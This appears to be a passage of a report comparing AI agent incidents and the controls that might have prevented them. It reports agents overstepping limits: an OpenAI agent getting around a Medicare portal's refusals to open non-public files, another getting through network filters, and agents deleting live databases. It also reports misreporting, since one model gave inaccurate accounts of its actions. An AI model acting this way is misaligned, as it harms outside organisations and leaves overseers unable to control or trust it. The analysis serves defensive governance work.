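The agents at Replit, PocketOS and AWS damaged systems that their users were responsible for, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into another organization's system. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI evaluation, not a customer deployment. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that the Australian government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and opened non-public files.

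Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent with internet access reached files on the portal that it had no permission to see. The files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Services Australia, which runs the portal, took it offline as a precaution on September 15, cutting off the researchers who use it.

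The main dispute was over how long OpenAI took to tell Australia about the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened, but didn't notify Australia until September 10. It sent the message to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have shared partial information sooner, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

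OpenAI had favoured autonomy over someone else's security. The shop's owner bears most of the cost of a wrong refund, so she has good reason to set her limits carefully. The breach at an Australian agency, by contrast, did OpenAI very little harm until the government announced it. A team that ranks its goals should therefore include limits on what its agent may do to outsiders, even though outsiders take no part in the ranking.

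The most direct control would have been a filter on the agent's connection that allowed only public pages from approved sites. But filters have gaps, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that another OpenAI agent got through one in the company's network restrictions in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

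Without internet access, an agent can't look up this year's Medicare spending. An evaluation could use saved copies of public pages instead. That would test most of the same skills, but not how the agent handles a live site that changes or rejects a request.

Finding such breaches afterwards is expensive. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It has also said it spends over $500,000 a day having its models search old records for more. Checking each connection as an agent makes it would probably cost less per breach and would prevent some of them.

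### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. In some tests, it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

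Weeks earlier, OpenAI had published the previous version's results on a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The company had built the test in response to a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for that version, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A customer who gave an agent more autonomy because of that result would have been relying on a property that the next version lacked. This is a practical reason to move an agent back a stage whenever its model changes.

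Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But the persistence that helps an agent overcome obstacles can also lead it to violate limits on its actions.

Suppose 5% of the shop's emails give an order number that doesn't exist. A lazy agent would pass all 500 to staff, at a cost of $1,250 a month. A persistent one might look for mistyped digits and settle half of them, but it might also search other customers' accounts for a matching order. The credentials described earlier would block those searches, so the shop could choose the persistent model with much less risk than if the agent could open every account.

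Shelving the model set OpenAI back nearly two months while it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It is hard to judge how far caution alone explains the decision. Australia had announced the Medicare breach four days before OpenAI shelved the model, so another agent that ignored its limits would have been especially embarrassing. The test results also come only from OpenAI. Still, holding back a model weeks before release is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than making a statement about responsible development.

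Bloomberg reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at complex professional work and produces documents that follow the user's directions more closely. These improvements in the quality of its work aren't evidence that OpenAI has solved the authorization problem.

### Companies that keep agents on simple tasks

Many companies give up autonomy before they have an incident. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) asked 505 decision makers at some of the world's largest companies what best described their company's most advanced agent. The survey was for *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a report that the research firm HFS produced with the IT company Infosys.

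| What the most advanced agent does | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Executes one task, such as sending a reminder | 29% |
| Handles several steps, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval | 31% |
| Makes decisions that depend on context | 20% |
| Sets goals and changes its plan as conditions change | 13% |
| Coordinates with people or other agents by itself | 7% |

Daher and colleagues add the 29% and the 31% and describe the total, 60%, as companies whose best agents perform "simple, rules-based tasks". That label doesn't appear in the survey answers. An agent that processes an invoice in several steps may well use a model's judgment at each step rather than follow fixed rules. The survey also found that 54% of companies confine their most advanced agent to a single task or department.

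The report concludes that companies are "choosing reliability over reach". Some probably had little choice, since 44% cite gaps in data and infrastructure and 20% are still debating who is responsible for the results. A company without up-to-date stock figures can't let an agent reorder stock, however much it trusts the model. Companies seem more deliberate about access, as only 12% are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

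It is unclear how much these companies lose by being cautious. While 26% report faster or more efficient processes, 28% report no measurable value so far. Among the companies that the report ranks as most advanced, which it calls "pioneers", 73% have agents that set goals or coordinate by themselves. But pioneers make up 6% of the sample, or about 30 companies, and HFS lists comfort with autonomous decisions among their typical characteristics, so the link between maturity and autonomy is partly built into the definition. Infosys also sells this kind of project, so it has a reason to present caution as something to overcome.

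Other surveys also found that companies limit what agents do on their own. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or work outside the core business (Fortune, 2025). Harvard Business Review Analytic Services conducted the survey, and the automation company Workato and AWS sponsored it. A report by HFS Research (2026) with the services company Genpact found that nearly 80% of companies run agents in supervised or assisted modes. Both HFS reports also state that 92% of executives expect agents to change how work gets done, so they may share respondents and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Pan and colleagues' finding that most deployed agents run few steps before a person intervenes is better evidence because it describes particular systems.

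In *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026), Amit Verma of the software company Neuron7.ai would set autonomy separately for each action, as the shop does, instead of confining the whole agent. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, thinks in the same article most businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now. But a weaker model isn't necessarily safer. In Li's tests of lost payment confirmations, the weaker models duplicated far more actions than the strong ones.

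### Controls that people switch off

A control can also fail by being so strict that people turn it off. The best-documented example is Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic had favoured security over speed with these prompts, but most active command-line users loosened them or turned them off at some point. The December outage would be another example if somebody at AWS had set Kiro not to ask for approval.

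How much a control protects depends on how many people keep it on as well as on what it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that strict prompts stop 90% of dangerous actions but only 40% of staff leave them on. If dangerous actions are equally common among all staff, the prompts stop 36% of them. A lighter check that stops 60% but stays on for 95% of staff would stop 57%. The lighter check compares less well if the people who turn prompts off are mostly those with little to lose, such as a programmer working on a disposable copy.

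People may also stop using the agent. In the illustration, a clerk who has to approve eight tool calls at two minutes each spends 16 minutes on an email she could answer by hand in five, so she would be right to ignore the agent. The HFS survey found that 52% of companies meet resistance to bringing agents into their workflows, but that figure covers every cause, including worries about jobs, so it doesn't measure how many deployments failed because the controls were too burdensome.

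Limits on an agent's access annoy people less than approval prompts do, provided the limits match the work. If an agent lacks the credential to delete a live database, nobody has to click a prompt to stop it, and an engineer working in the staging environment will rarely notice that the credential is missing.

### What incident reports leave out

All these cases became public because someone chose to publish them or couldn't keep them quiet. Lemkin and Crane described theirs on social media, where Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Companies have less reason to publicise their own failures. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI knew about an incident in Germany for weeks but discussed it publicly only after Reuters reported it. The company admitted it needed to disclose more and said the industry had no clear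 standard for reporting such behaviour.

Failures that don't disrupt service are harder to discover. A missing database stops a business within minutes, but Services Australia didn't notice the Medicare breach in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's email, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without that email. A refund agent that overpays by $5 each time may never appear in any list of incidents, even if the total is large.

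Reports also disagree about basic facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes permanent data loss at Replit, although Lemkin recovered the data. When a Swedish television production lost a finished season weeks before broadcast, a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". A count of incidents could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whose account it accepts.

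Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. A Russian news report, RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, gives more of Cyera's figures. Cyera's researchers examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that involved companies. They recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which were deletions. The difference between 188 and 137 suggests that the total depends on what counts as damage.

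Agents in Cyera's cases almost always had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for approval before running dangerous commands. How strongly this supports asking for approval depends on how common such agents are. If 95% of all agents worked that way and caused 95% of the incidents, the other agents would have caused incidents at the same rate. Nobody has published the number of agents in use under each kind of control, so these cases can't show whether asking for approval prevents incidents.

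Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate assumes the person would have refused. The paid testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused, but someone asked once a month to approve deleting a live database would probably be more attentive.

Few studies compare incident rates between control regimes. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes close, but users chose their own mode. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Mandatory reporting would improve the count of incidents, but to calculate a rate, regulators would also need to know how many agents ran without incident under the same controls.

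### The cases compared

The last column of this table is a judgment about what would probably have worked, since nobody has rerun these events with a different control. It favours access limits over human approval because access limits don't depend on someone spotting the danger in time.

| Case | Goal favoured | Goal that gave way | Control most likely to have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
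| Replit, July 2025 | Speed and autonomy | Security, when the agent deleted live data during a freeze | A separate database for development |
| AWS, December 2025 (cause disputed) | Speed and autonomy | Reliability, with a 13-hour outage | Narrower permissions for the agent than for the engineer |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Speed and autonomy | Reliability, with 30 hours of disruption | A credential that works only in staging, with delayed deletion as a backstop |
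| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Autonomy | The security of an outside organisation | A filter that allows only public pages on approved sites |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Security | Speed of release | Tests of scope before release, which did change the outcome |
| Companies in the HFS survey, 2026 | Reliability | Autonomy | Measured error rates, to show which tasks could safely have more autonomy |
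| Claude Code's approval prompts, until August 2026 | Security | Speed, and then security too when users turned the prompts off | Fewer prompts, with firm limits on what the agent can reach |
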